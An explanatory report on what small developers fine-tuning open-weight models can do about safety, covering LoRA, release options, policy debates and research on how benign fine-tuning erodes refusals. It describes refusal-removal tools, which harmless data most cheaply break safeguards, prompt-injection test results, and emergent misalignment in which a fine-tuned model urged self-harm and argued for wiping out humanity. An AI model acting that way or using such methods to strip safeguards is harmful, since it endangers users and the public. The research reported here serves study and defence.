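# What small developers and fine-tuners of open-weight models can do about safety

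## Small developers, open-weight models and the work of a safety team

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all released language models this way, and many much smaller developers build on them, including startups, university groups and individuals working in their spare time. They alter a model for a particular purpose, then run it for users or publish it for download. Large AI companies employ staff whose whole job is to keep models from giving harmful help. Small developers usually have nobody in that role, although their changes can damage the protections that came with the model. There is no agreed answer on how much they can do about this with the resources they have.

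### What comes in the download

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight or parameter. Training adjusts these numbers until the network does its task well. An 8-billion-parameter model is a list of eight billion numbers, plus a fairly short program for multiplying them in the right order. At the usual two bytes per number, the list takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a single good graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computing.

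A hypothetical three-person company wants to sell a customer-support assistant to online furniture shops. Two of them write software and the third handles the rest of the business. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the science by more than 100 independent experts. So the company downloads an 8-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. A larger firm, the original developer, released the model.

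The model comes in two versions. The base model is what the original developer had after pre-training, the long first stage of training on an enormous quantity of text. It only continues text, so if a customer asks it a question, it may well produce three more, because questions on the web often come in lists. The company takes the instruct model, which has had a second round of training on what *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as human-generated pairs of instructions and responses, and will normally answer the question.

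This second round of training also produces the model's refusals. The original developer trains the network on examples of declining harmful requests. People then rate the model's answers, and further training rewards the kind of answer they rated well. Many developers add adversarial training, in which they write prompts designed to trick the model and train it to withstand them. The resulting tendency to refuse depends on the same eight billion numbers as the model's grammar and politeness, so the file contains no separate list of forbidden topics that the company could inspect or lock. Anything that changes those numbers, including training on harmless material, can therefore weaken the refusals.

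The company wants to change the model's weights so that the assistant can answer questions about returns, delivery windows and missing screws, and it has 5,000 old support conversations to train on. Training an existing model further on a smaller dataset like this is called fine-tuning. At each point in a conversation, the software checks the probability *p* that the model gave to the word the human agent wrote next. The penalty for that word is −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is close to 0. The software then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total penalty, and goes through the conversations again, perhaps two or three times.

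Doing this to all the weights takes a lot of memory. Besides the weights themselves, the software has to hold a correction for each one and some running averages, and in a common setup that comes to about 16 bytes per weight, or 128 gigabytes for this model. Most small developers use a shortcut, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The weights sit in large grids, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix *W* frozen and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

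*W′* = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, together they hold about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. *A* and *B* make up an adapter, a small file that the company can attach to the original model, detach, or add permanently into the weights.

Attaching the adapter gives the company a derivative, a new model made by changing the weights of another. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) also counts models made by continued pre-training, which trains the model on a lot more raw text, and by quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. (At four bits per weight, the 16 gigabytes shrink to four.) People also make derivatives of derivatives, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps them as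 family trees linking each fine-tuned model to its parent. Some branches consist of models that people have deliberately changed to stop them refusing requests.

### Four kinds of small developer

A small developer here means anyone who trains or changes models without a dedicated safety team. Few figures have been published on the staff and budgets of such groups, so any description of their resources is partly approximate. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, sorts people who might misuse a model by what they can do to it. "Skilled developers" have one machine and publicly available LoRA and model-editing tools. "Professional teams" can fine-tune all of a model's weights and build whole systems around it. These tiers are also useful for describing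 people with no bad intentions, and most small developers fall into one of these two.

**A startup that trains its own model** is the best equipped of the four. It needs several machine-learning engineers and weeks on a rented GPU cluster, usually to train only a small or specialised model. Hugging Face trains models alongside its hosting business, including the SmolLM series, which *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) lists among its projects. A startup's model trained this way inherits no refusals, so the startup has to build any safeguards itself. The startup is also the most legally exposed of the four. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, and a firm that trained its model from scratch cannot claim that another firm is the provider. The heavier duties, including adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents,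 apply to providers of models "with systemic risk", a category unlikely to include a small startup's model.

The three-person company is **a startup that adapts someone else's model**. Its engineers know software better than machine learning, and training an adapter may take them a few hours on one rented GPU. It has contracts with the shops and handles their customers' personal data, so ordinary commercial and privacy law applies to it before any AI law does. It also has to obey the original model's licence. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for instance, permits commercial use but requires users to follow an acceptable-use policy and credit Meta. Under the EU rule, as Tse and colleagues summarise it, a company like this becomes a provider in its own right once its modifications significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Teaching a model about sofa deliveries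 almost certainly doesn't change it that much.

**An academic group** typically means a supervisor and a few students who share a university cluster or own a handful of GPUs, which is enough for a good deal of work. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) looked mostly at open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, which can likely run on one GPU or a small cluster. Researchers want the weights because they can examine the model's internals and because no company can withdraw the version their findings depend on. The university normally gives them legal support. Continuity is a weak spot, because the student who fine-tuned the model graduates, and the weights may still be online two years later with nobody answering messages about them.

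**A hobbyist** has one computer, often with a graphics card bought for games, and works with small or heavily quantized models. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) examines Hugging Face discussion threads that illustrate this kind of work, including a question about fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a Korean dataset. Hobbyists have no company to limit their liability, so in principle their exposure is personal and unlimited, but in practice many publish under a pseudonym and have too little money to be worth suing.

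For all four, it is still unclear who is legally responsible for the harm when somebody modifies an open-weight model for a bad purpose after its release. Neither Tse and colleagues nor the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this major question settled.

### The four jobs of a safety team

Even the largest companies have few safety staff compared with the people making models more capable. In a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that those working on safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Olson describes the estimate as rough, but that would still be a few hundred people. Their work divides fairly naturally into four jobs.

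The first is protecting safeguards during training. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic's Safeguards team works with the staff who fine-tune its models. They discuss which behaviours the model should and shouldn't have, and bring in outside specialists on subjects such as self-harm. When a test turns up a harmful answer, they may change the reward used in training or the system prompt, which is the model's standing instructions. The furniture company has the narrower job of not damaging the refusals that someone else built into the model.

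Anthropic then tests the model before release, using requests that clearly violate its usage policy, ambiguous requests and long conversations. Its own models grade the answers, and people check the grading. It also works with government bodies and private firms to find out how much the model could help with weapons and cyberattacks. These tests can change a product. Before launching a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, the company concluded that the tool could help people produce spam, so it built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts.

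Monitoring starts once people are using the model. Classifiers, which are models trained or instructed to detect one kind of violation, check the traffic in real time. They can trigger extra instructions to the main model or, in limited cases, stop the answer. Slower methods analyze many conversations together to find abuse that no single message would reveal, such as an automated influence campaign.

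The last job is responding to problems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out the steps. A report may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff decide whether it counts as a safety incident and how severe it is, then a response team contains the damage and works out the cause and scope. Longer-term fixes follow, along with a report to the authorities where the law requires one. A questionnaire on company practices from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, gives an idea of the most thorough version. Its answer options included a tested ability to return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours, and a named incident commander with a round-the-clock duty roster, which a team of three could not staff.

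### Serving a model and publishing its weights

The furniture company can release its assistant in two ways. If it serves the model, the weights stay on computers it owns or rents, and the company receives customers' messages. If it publishes the weights, it uploads them to a hosting platform and other people run them wherever they like. This choice changes each of the four jobs.

| Job | Serving the model | Publishing the weights |
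|---|---|---|
| Protecting safeguards | The company can back up weakened refusals with a filter and a strict system prompt | The refusals in the weights travel with every copy; a downloader can drop the filter and the prompt |
| Testing | One known setup to test, and to test again after each change | Other people will run it in unknown setups and make further derivatives |
| Monitoring | Conversation logs, user accounts, alerts | Download counts, public comments, and whatever people choose to report |
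| Responding | Suspend a user, go back to last week's version, switch the service off | Post a warning, upload a corrected version, delete the page |

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that it serves from its own systems. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) recounts that outside evaluators found the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and that OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a repaired version, but it could not have replaced the copies already on other people's machines.

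The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removing a model from a hosting platform as a significant barrier to many casual misusers, though a determined person can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. Developers can also release a guard model, a separate model that screens requests and answers, along with the weights. Downloaders can switch it off, but Tse and colleagues point out that it still helps to prevent accidental misuse and gives the next developer something to start from.

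A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control only over the copies people download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do, from limiting how fast someone sends requests to discontinuing the model, and notes that none of these controls work on a downloaded copy. A company that hosts a model for its shops and also publishes the weights can still use all of them on its own service. As a middle option, it could release the weights only to people who apply and give their names, or install the model on one shop's own server under a contract. It would then at least know whom to contact, though it still couldn't see what people asked the model.

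Serving a model gives a small developer these controls but not the staff to operate them. Anthropic advises companies that build on Claude to consider requiring accounts, to warn or suspend repeat offenders, and to restrict users to a limited set of prompts where the product allows it. Most of these measures would also work for a self-hosted furniture assistant, but one of the three people has to set them up and then review the results. Publishing the weights requires much less attention afterwards, mainly because the developer can do so little after the upload, and nearly all the useful work has to happen before it.

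## Four views of what small developers can and should do

People disagree about how much of that work a small team can do and how much others should do for it. Some think a small team can do enough, because it inherits a model's refusals and can add free tools. Others think only the original developer can provide protection worth having, because anyone who gets the model later can undo the rest. A third group wants models to answer what people ask, and holds the user or whoever builds the application responsible. A fourth thinks hosting platforms, regulators and public testing bodies have to supply what small teams lack. Many people hold more than one of these views. Kevin Klyman of Stanford University, for example, is an author of both the fullest statement of the first view and a leading paper behind the second.

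### Small teams can do enough

In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University gathered more than 45 researchers and practitioners in San Francisco to work on the safety of open models. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) report the results in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*. They argue that safety is at least as much a property of a system as of a model. The furniture company didn't train the original model, but it controls other parts of the system: any guard model that screens messages, the assistant's standing instructions, and the limits on what the assistant can look up or change.

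It also starts with the instruct model's refusals. François and colleagues treat the choice of that model as a developer's first safety decision, and they strongly recommend checking public safety benchmarks before making it. Nobody else can then change the developer's open weights, whereas a company using a closed model online may find that an update has unexpectedly changed what the model refuses.

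The free tools are supposed to come largely from bodies such as ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that launched in Paris in February 2025. François, in *Launching ROOST*, put its initial funding at $28 million. In *ROOST*, Mozilla leaders Surman and Bdeir wrote that many startups, non-profits and governments lack "even the most basic safety tools" that large technology companies have. ROOST aims to build the components once, maintain them, and give them to everybody. Its example is a startup that can report child safety problems for the first time. OpenAI has contributed a guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard, and said in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* that "safety tools should be available for all to study, modify and reuse".

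Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes its training data and code as well as its weights. Its *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024) described safety as too big a problem for any one institute, and likened many fixes for closed models to band-aids that each cover one narrow behaviour. Ai2 instead lets outsiders study how a behaviour arose in training. Its *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) added that smaller labs often rely on other people's models, data and code because they could never reproduce them. On this account, restricting openness would keep the groups least able to replace these resources from doing safety research.

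The same thinking has wide support in the industry. In 2023, an open letter coordinated by Mozilla and Columbia called openness "an antidote not a poison". By early August 2026, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They include Hugging Face, Mozilla and the research group EleutherAI, as well as large companies such as Google and Nvidia. The signatories compare open models with open-source software, which many people can check for faults and repair. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

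None of these people claims that small teams already have everything they need. In *ROOST*, written for Hugging Face, Jernite conceded that small developers often can't build safety tools from scratch, and that ready-made ones may not suit their projects. François and colleagues found that tools duplicate one another and often don't work together, which raises the cost of using them. This affects developers of open models most, because closed models usually come with some filtering built into the service. The 2026 letter acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and calls for government funding of shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. So the claim is partly a forecast that small teams could do enough if someone gave them better tools. Some of the people making it also have a stake in it. François is ROOST's founding president, and several of the letter's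 signatories sell the chips and cloud services on which people run open models.

### Protection has to come from the original developer

A filter helps developers who want one, but Casper and colleagues worry more about people who would switch it off. Although refusals are harder to remove, enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. After that, the only remaining limit on harm is the information in the model. If the original developer kept material on biological weapons out of the pre-training data, someone who removes the refusals gets a model that will answer questions on the subject but contains little information about it. They would first have to find data on the subject and train the model on it.

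The three-person company can't do this for itself, because pre-training is over by the time it downloads the weights, and what the model learned then is hard to remove. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Casper was enthusiastic about filtering the training data but said that research on protections developers add after pre-training "hasn't been going so well".

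FAR.AI has another reason for wanting stronger built-in protection. Its software, *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measures how much more dangerous a model becomes once someone strips its safeguards. In two families of models, this gap widened as the models got larger. That makes sense, because a model with more knowledge can give more dangerous help once it no longer refuses. If this pattern holds for newer models, safeguards of the same strength protect people less with each generation.

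Release is also permanent. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks increasingly capable open models become harder to control because nobody can revoke or update the weights. A developer can draw a less drastic conclusion from the same fact. Thinking Machines, which had just published two open-weight models, recommends in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that developers test what a model can do with its guardrails removed and widen access in stages as the evidence allows.

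Under this view, most small developers have to do fairly little. They should choose a well-protected model, avoid damaging its protections, and perhaps keep quiet about any method they discover for breaking them. A startup that trains a model from scratch is the original developer, so it would also have to filter an enormous amount of training text with a staff of perhaps a dozen.

Its supporters acknowledge several points against it. Casper and colleagues hope only to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous", and they are unsure whether even that is achievable, because an attack that takes thousands of training steps may still cost only tens of dollars. Thinking Machines calls reducing dangerous capabilities an active research question. Casper also said in the talk that it is hard to overstate the benefits of open models, which spread power more widely and make much safety research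 possible.

According to Axios, Nvidia replied to Amodei that misuse is "not unique to open systems". That is true, but it doesn't address the point about revoking a release. I think a better objection is that this view concerns a narrow set of harms. Leaving virology papers out of the training data may well stop a model from helping with a weapon, but it won't stop the furniture assistant from encouraging a distressed customer to hurt themselves, because that takes no specialist knowledge. For harms of that kind, someone still has to maintain the refusals and the filter.

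### The model should answer

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann wrote Heretic, a program that removes refusals from open-weight models. He calls what it removes "censorship" and what is left "an answering machine" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, he argues that a model retrieves and processes information, much as a search engine does. He says criminals will use it because it is a tool, and people use tools for all sorts of purposes.

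Weidmann's other argument is about power. He finds it intellectually stifling that a "very small set of entities", meaning the big AI companies, currently decides what everyone else may ask. He also expects governments and large firms to have unrestricted models whatever happens, and thinks the existing distribution of power will become permanent if ordinary people can't have them too. This is a serious argument even if models with their safeguards removed do some damage, because someone could still think it worse for a few companies to decide what the public may know.

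Nous Research, a startup with dozens of staff, makes a more commercial version of the case. When it introduced Hermes 3, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1, it complained that many models refuse simple questions and "hallucinate an authority's form of morality". It wants to make AI that fits each user's needs and wishes. When it announced the next version, Hermes 4, it described the model as "unencumbered by censorship, and neutrally aligned". VentureBeat said the company prefers transparency and user control to corporate gatekeeping. In the same article, Tommy Shaughnessy, one of the company's investors, said that an open-source model that refuses everything is pointless. Nous Research also signed the 2026 open letter, as did organisations that are building filters.

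Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails have legitimate uses in cybersecurity research and in catching criminals. For example, a model's refusal is an obstacle to a security tester who needs a convincing phishing email for a staff exercise. And if safety belongs to the whole system, as François and colleagues say, it seems natural to let the model answer everything and have the application filter the output. The furniture company could block off-topic requests itself, whether or not the model would have refused them.

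François and colleagues don't go that far, and consider the safety of the underlying model crucial. They distinguish a system tuned for harm, which they liken to a weapon, from a general-purpose one, which they liken to a hammer. Weidmann's tool argument works for general-purpose systems. Whether it also covers a model with its safeguards removed depends on the intent of the person who removed them, and the same file may be equally useful to a novelist and a fraudster.

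The search-engine comparison is also weak because a model, unlike a page of search results, can tell a lonely and angry person that their idea is wonderful. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told NPR that some of these models respond to talk of building a bomb with bubbly enthusiasm.

Even sellers of such models keep some refusals. A startup called Abliteration offers one for offensive cybersecurity work, but it still won't produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm, according to a Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). The company thus concedes that a model should sometimes refuse, but disagrees with Anthropic and OpenAI about when.

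### Platforms, regulators and public bodies must supply the rest

In 2025 California passed a law requiring operating-system makers to ask for a user's age during account setup and pass an age range on to applications. This is easy for Apple or Microsoft, but volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, a free operating system, and some of these have no central user accounts. In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) describes how legislators rewrote the law after open-source groups pointed this out. It no longer treats someone as an operating-system provider if they distribute the software under a licence that lets others copy, change and pass it on.

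Slater concludes from the episode that duties should depend on what an actor knows and controls, and that openness alone shouldn't earn an exemption. Applied to AI, this rule would require little of a hobbyist who has published an adapter, and more of the furniture company while it runs its own service. Slater attributes the open-source groups' win to having people who could read a bill and negotiate over it, and warns that most small projects have no such people and that more bills are coming.

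Other people with this view put more weight on restricting access. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that hosting models with their safeguards removed makes Hugging Face "a natural magnet for the bad guys". In the 商傳媒 report, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected to US companies selling dangerous capabilities without regulation. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control when they publish weights, but argues that governments can still act if they pick the right chokepoints.

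In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the government should help produce better models. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and Hedlin thinks the United States will leave the field to others unless it makes safer models a national priority. This matters for small developers because their models inherit refusals from the base model. If the best free model has weak safeguards, thousands of derivatives will start with weak safeguards, however careful their developers are.

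Casper and colleagues, who focus mainly on the original developer, also want shared infrastructure that can test thousands of models. No academic group could do that alone, because new models appear constantly, their designs differ, and testing whether a model resists tampering means fine-tuning it, perhaps many times. A public body could run the same tests on everyone's models and publish the results, so that a three-person company could look up a model before downloading it.

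Supporters of outside help admit that it would not stop all misuse. Woodward accepts that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, and objects mainly to offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed. Casper and colleagues note that platforms struggle to find the models that break their rules. According to NPR, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that it can be hard to tell legitimate uses from malicious ones once weights are public. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish how refusals can be removed, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about hosting such models.

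### Where the views part

This dispute is partly about values. Measurement can't settle Weidmann's concern about whether the right people are deciding what a model may say. But much of the rest depends on six questions that evidence can at least partly answer.

One disagreement is about how much protection small developers lose by accident. The case for small teams assumes that inherited refusals mostly survive ordinary fine-tuning. Suppose the furniture company trains a model on its 5,000 support conversations. If the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model fulfils, rises from 3 per cent to 4, the model has kept most of its protection. If the rate rises to 40 per cent, the company has unknowingly published a much less safe model than the one it downloaded, and advice to "choose a good model" doesn't help much. Casper and colleagues already count harmless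 fine-tuning among the changes that can bring out harmful behaviour, so the disagreement is mainly about how often this happens and how severe it is.

People also disagree about whether anyone can prevent deliberate removal of safeguards, though "prevent" is probably too strong a word, since even the strongest supporters of built-in protection hope only to make removal slower and more expensive. A defence that costs an attacker $50 to defeat might discourage a bored teenager but make no difference to a criminal group. If no affordable defence stops either of them, the original developer's only effective choice is whether to release a dangerous model at all, which would be a problem for everybody who wants both open weights and strong safeguards.

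Small teams may not use the free tools available to them. François and colleagues say that reputation often motivates developers to add safeguards where regulation is unsettled. A hobbyist using a pseudonym has much less reputation to protect than a startup that could lose contracts. If most small developers do nothing, better tools alone won't change much, and the argument for rules or safer defaults gets stronger.

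Cheap protection and testing may not work well. A guard model that fits on one GPU might miss too many harmful requests, or block so many harmless ones that the company switches it off. A small test might fail to detect that fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals. François and colleagues found that safety benchmarks are scarce for languages other than English and for models that handle images or sound, so a developer working on a Korean chatbot may have no ready-made test to run.

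The camps mostly accept the same facts about monitoring how people use a model but draw opposite conclusions. Casper and colleagues count the lack of central monitoring as one of the main difficulties in managing the risk, while Slater points out that running a model locally lets people keep sensitive data to themselves. A doctor, for example, could summarise patient notes without sending them to a company. Evidence could still settle how much anyone can learn indirectly from download counts, public reports, or methods for working out which model another one came from.

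The last disagreement is over enforcement. Relying on platforms and regulators works only if at least one of them has real leverage over the developers who cause harm. Weidmann is already working to keep Heretic available if platforms start removing the models it produces. American regulators can reach an American startup far more easily than a Chinese lab or an anonymous account. Woodward's argument requires only that platform removals make models stripped of their safeguards harder for casual users to find. Stopping a determined group would take much more, and it isn't obvious that any of the four camps knows how.

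## How much safety ordinary fine-tuning loses

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and co-authors fine-tuned the chat models Llama-2-7b-Chat (Meta) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday requests with helpful answers and no harmful content. Both models still gave more harmful answers on average after fine-tuning than before, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025).

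Qi and co-authors offered two possible reasons why fine-tuning makes a model less safe. The model may forget its safety training, or training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to be harmless. Researchers have since tested the first explanation, and it looks mostly wrong.

### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. An answer that begins "I can't" will almost always continue as a refusal, while one that begins "1." will usually continue as a list of instructions. Safety training can therefore achieve a lot just by changing how answers to harmful requests begin, and Qi and colleagues argued in 2025 that it does little more. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists their account as one of a few explanations for why safety is so easy to lose.

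Fine-tuning also trains the beginning of every answer. The furniture company's human agents opened their replies with "Hi", "Thanks" or "Sure". No customer asked how to make a weapon, so the examples include no refusals of that request. Each example makes a friendly opening slightly more probable. The same weights produce the openings to all other requests, so "Sure" may become more likely there too, and even a small shift in the first token's probabilities can change the whole answer.

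In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) looked for this shift inside the models. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using five harmless datasets. In 84 of the 138, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

As a model reads text, it computes a long list of numbers at each token. Cao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that turns such a list into one score, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in each original model. They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. They measured how far apart the two groups of requests scored:

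*d′* = (mean score of harmful requests − mean score of harmless requests) / pooled standard deviation

At the last token of the request, *d′* was between 97 and 113 per cent of its original value in every fine-tuned model. The models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests, even when they fulfilled most of the harmful ones.

The change appeared a few tokens later, at the end of the formatting that starts the assistant's turn, just before the model produces its first word. There, the 84 versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38 per cent of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, against 87 per cent for the other 54. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and those a model went on to fulfil had moved furthest.

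One example is a request for instructions on robbing a bank. On a scale where harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones average 1, the request scored 1.02 in the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, just before the model refused. After training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, the score was 0.52 and the model began a numbered plan. After the same amount of training on school maths problems, the score was 1.01 and the model still refused.

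Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view from the geometry of the weights in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They argue that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the output that routes harmful requests to a refusal, which would explain why refusals are easy to lose and fairly easy to recover. This isn't proven, because a probe shows that information is present but not that the model uses it. Cao and colleagues leave open whether the drift causes the weaker refusals or only accompanies them. Their probe also did less well on requests from sources it hadn't been fitted to. On those requests, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84 per cent of the separation at the request itself.

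### Which harmless data do the damage

The type of data made a large difference. In their main set of runs, Cao and colleagues trained adapters for seven of the models on five datasets. Three of these, Alpaca, Dolly and the coding collection Code-Alpaca, consist of varied instructions with direct answers. They weakened refusals in 54 of 63 runs, and harmful compliance rose by a median of 22, 22 and 15 points respectively. The other two, school maths problems and medical exam questions, weakened refusals in only 3 of 42 runs, all with OLMo-2-13B trained on the maths problems.

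One plausible reason is that Alpaca trains a model to answer any open question immediately, while worked arithmetic problems look nothing like answers to harmful requests. This can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo-2-13B's harmful compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after fine-tuning on arithmetic alone.

Fraser and colleagues tested whether the training process itself was to blame. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, but replaced the answers with ones the model had written. The software, the adapter and the number of examples all stayed the same. Harmful compliance rose far less than it did with the original answers, and with Dolly it even fell slightly after one pass through the data. New content therefore seems to do most of the harm. (Fraser and colleagues describe their models as instruction-tuned, but their links lead to the base versions, so it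 is unclear how strong the refusals were at the start.)

How much safety a model loses may also depend on how similar the new data is to the examples that originally taught it to refuse. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested this. Developers of commercial models don't publish their full safety training, so the researchers did their own. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model to follow instructions, then gathered about 7,800 harmful requests with safe answers. For each later fine-tuning task, they trained three versions of the model, using the 5,000 safety examples most similar to the task data, the 5,000 least similar, and a random 5,000. They measured similarity by comparing the numbers the model computes internally for each example.

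All three versions initially gave harmful answers to about 7 per cent of test requests. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the rate rose to 45 per cent for the version with the most similar safety data, 41 per cent for the one with the random set and 40 per cent for the one with the least similar. The largest gap was 80 per cent against 70, in a 13-billion-parameter model trained to summarise chat messages. More similar safety data fairly consistently led to more harmful answers after fine-tuning, although the pattern reversed in one test where the fine-tuning data were themselves harmful.

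Similarity matters, but its effect is much smaller than the overall loss of safety. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, even the model with the best-chosen safety data gave harmful answers to 40 per cent of the test requests. The quantity of safety data mattered more. The rate after Alpaca was 32 per cent with all 7,800 safety examples and 55 per cent with none. The safeguards built for this experiment were probably weaker than those of a commercial instruct model, so the absolute figures may overstate how often such a model would give harmful answers after fine-tuning.

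In the same experiments, Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter models on just 100 harmless Alpaca examples, mostly questions that ask for a list. Harmful answers rose from about 7 per cent to between 72 and 74 per cent, slightly more than after fine-tuning on 100 deliberately harmful examples. This fits the first-words account, since a model that starts every answer with "1." has little chance to refuse. The furniture company might accidentally weaken its assistant's safety in a similar way by training it mainly on numbered assembly steps.

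### Security data from the University of Kent

Some small developers have good reasons to train on less benign data. A security firm, for example, may want a model that can explain how attacks work. To test the effect of such training, ElZemity, Arief and Li of the University of Kent fine-tuned four open-weight models on 54,928 question-and-answer pairs about malware, phishing and other attacks (*Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*, 2025). The pairs describe attacks step by step but contain no working malicious code.

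They then ran 14,395 tests with garak, a free red-teaming program, and calculated the share that each model failed. The table shows two of the seven test categories. Prompt injection means inserting instructions into a model's input to override the ones it should follow.

| Model | Prompt injection, before | After | Misinformation, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 9.1% | 68.7% | 16.0% | 74.6% |
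| Llama 3 8B | 8.6% | 63.2% | 14.9% | 72.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.8% | 71.4% | 17.2% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 9.5% | 72.0% | 17.6% | 77.5% |

Failure rates rose by 40 to 64 percentage points in every category and every model. These increases don't show what harmless data do, because the training answers explained how to carry out attacks. ElZemity and colleagues also rewrote the training pairs to add warnings, legal limits and defensive context, and trained the models again. With this version, failures on prompt injection stayed between 4 and 7 per cent. So most of the increase came from how the answers handled the technical subject.

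The categories also mix quite different faults. "Misinformation", for example, includes inventing software packages that don't exist, which is a nuisance and sometimes a security risk but has little to do with refusing harmful requests.

### When narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse in ways unrelated to refusals. Betley and co-authors fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on writing insecure code. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley and co-authors called this emergent misalignment. Other groups have since produced it with bad advice on various subjects and even with data whose individual examples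 look harmless, such as statements of aesthetic preference.

In November 2026, Domingues and colleagues published the broadest comparison so far. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause the problem, then tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. If a model misbehaved at a rate *r* before training and *r′* afterwards, its score was

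Δ = (*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now misbehaves every time. For example, a rise in the misbehaviour rate from 20 to 60 per cent gives 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

Averaged over all the datasets and behaviours, Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565 and Llama-3.3-70B 0.306. Four models scored around 0.2, Gemma-4-31B scored 0.079, and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001. Size didn't predict the result. The two newest models did best, which is encouraging, but because of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design, the adapters reached only part of each layer in most of the network, so training all of its weights might have a larger effect.

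For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers. The score stayed near zero, so ordinary, well-meant data didn't produce this kind of damage. The models' refusal rates changed by at most about 6 points on average, so a developer who tested only for refusals could easily miss the problem.

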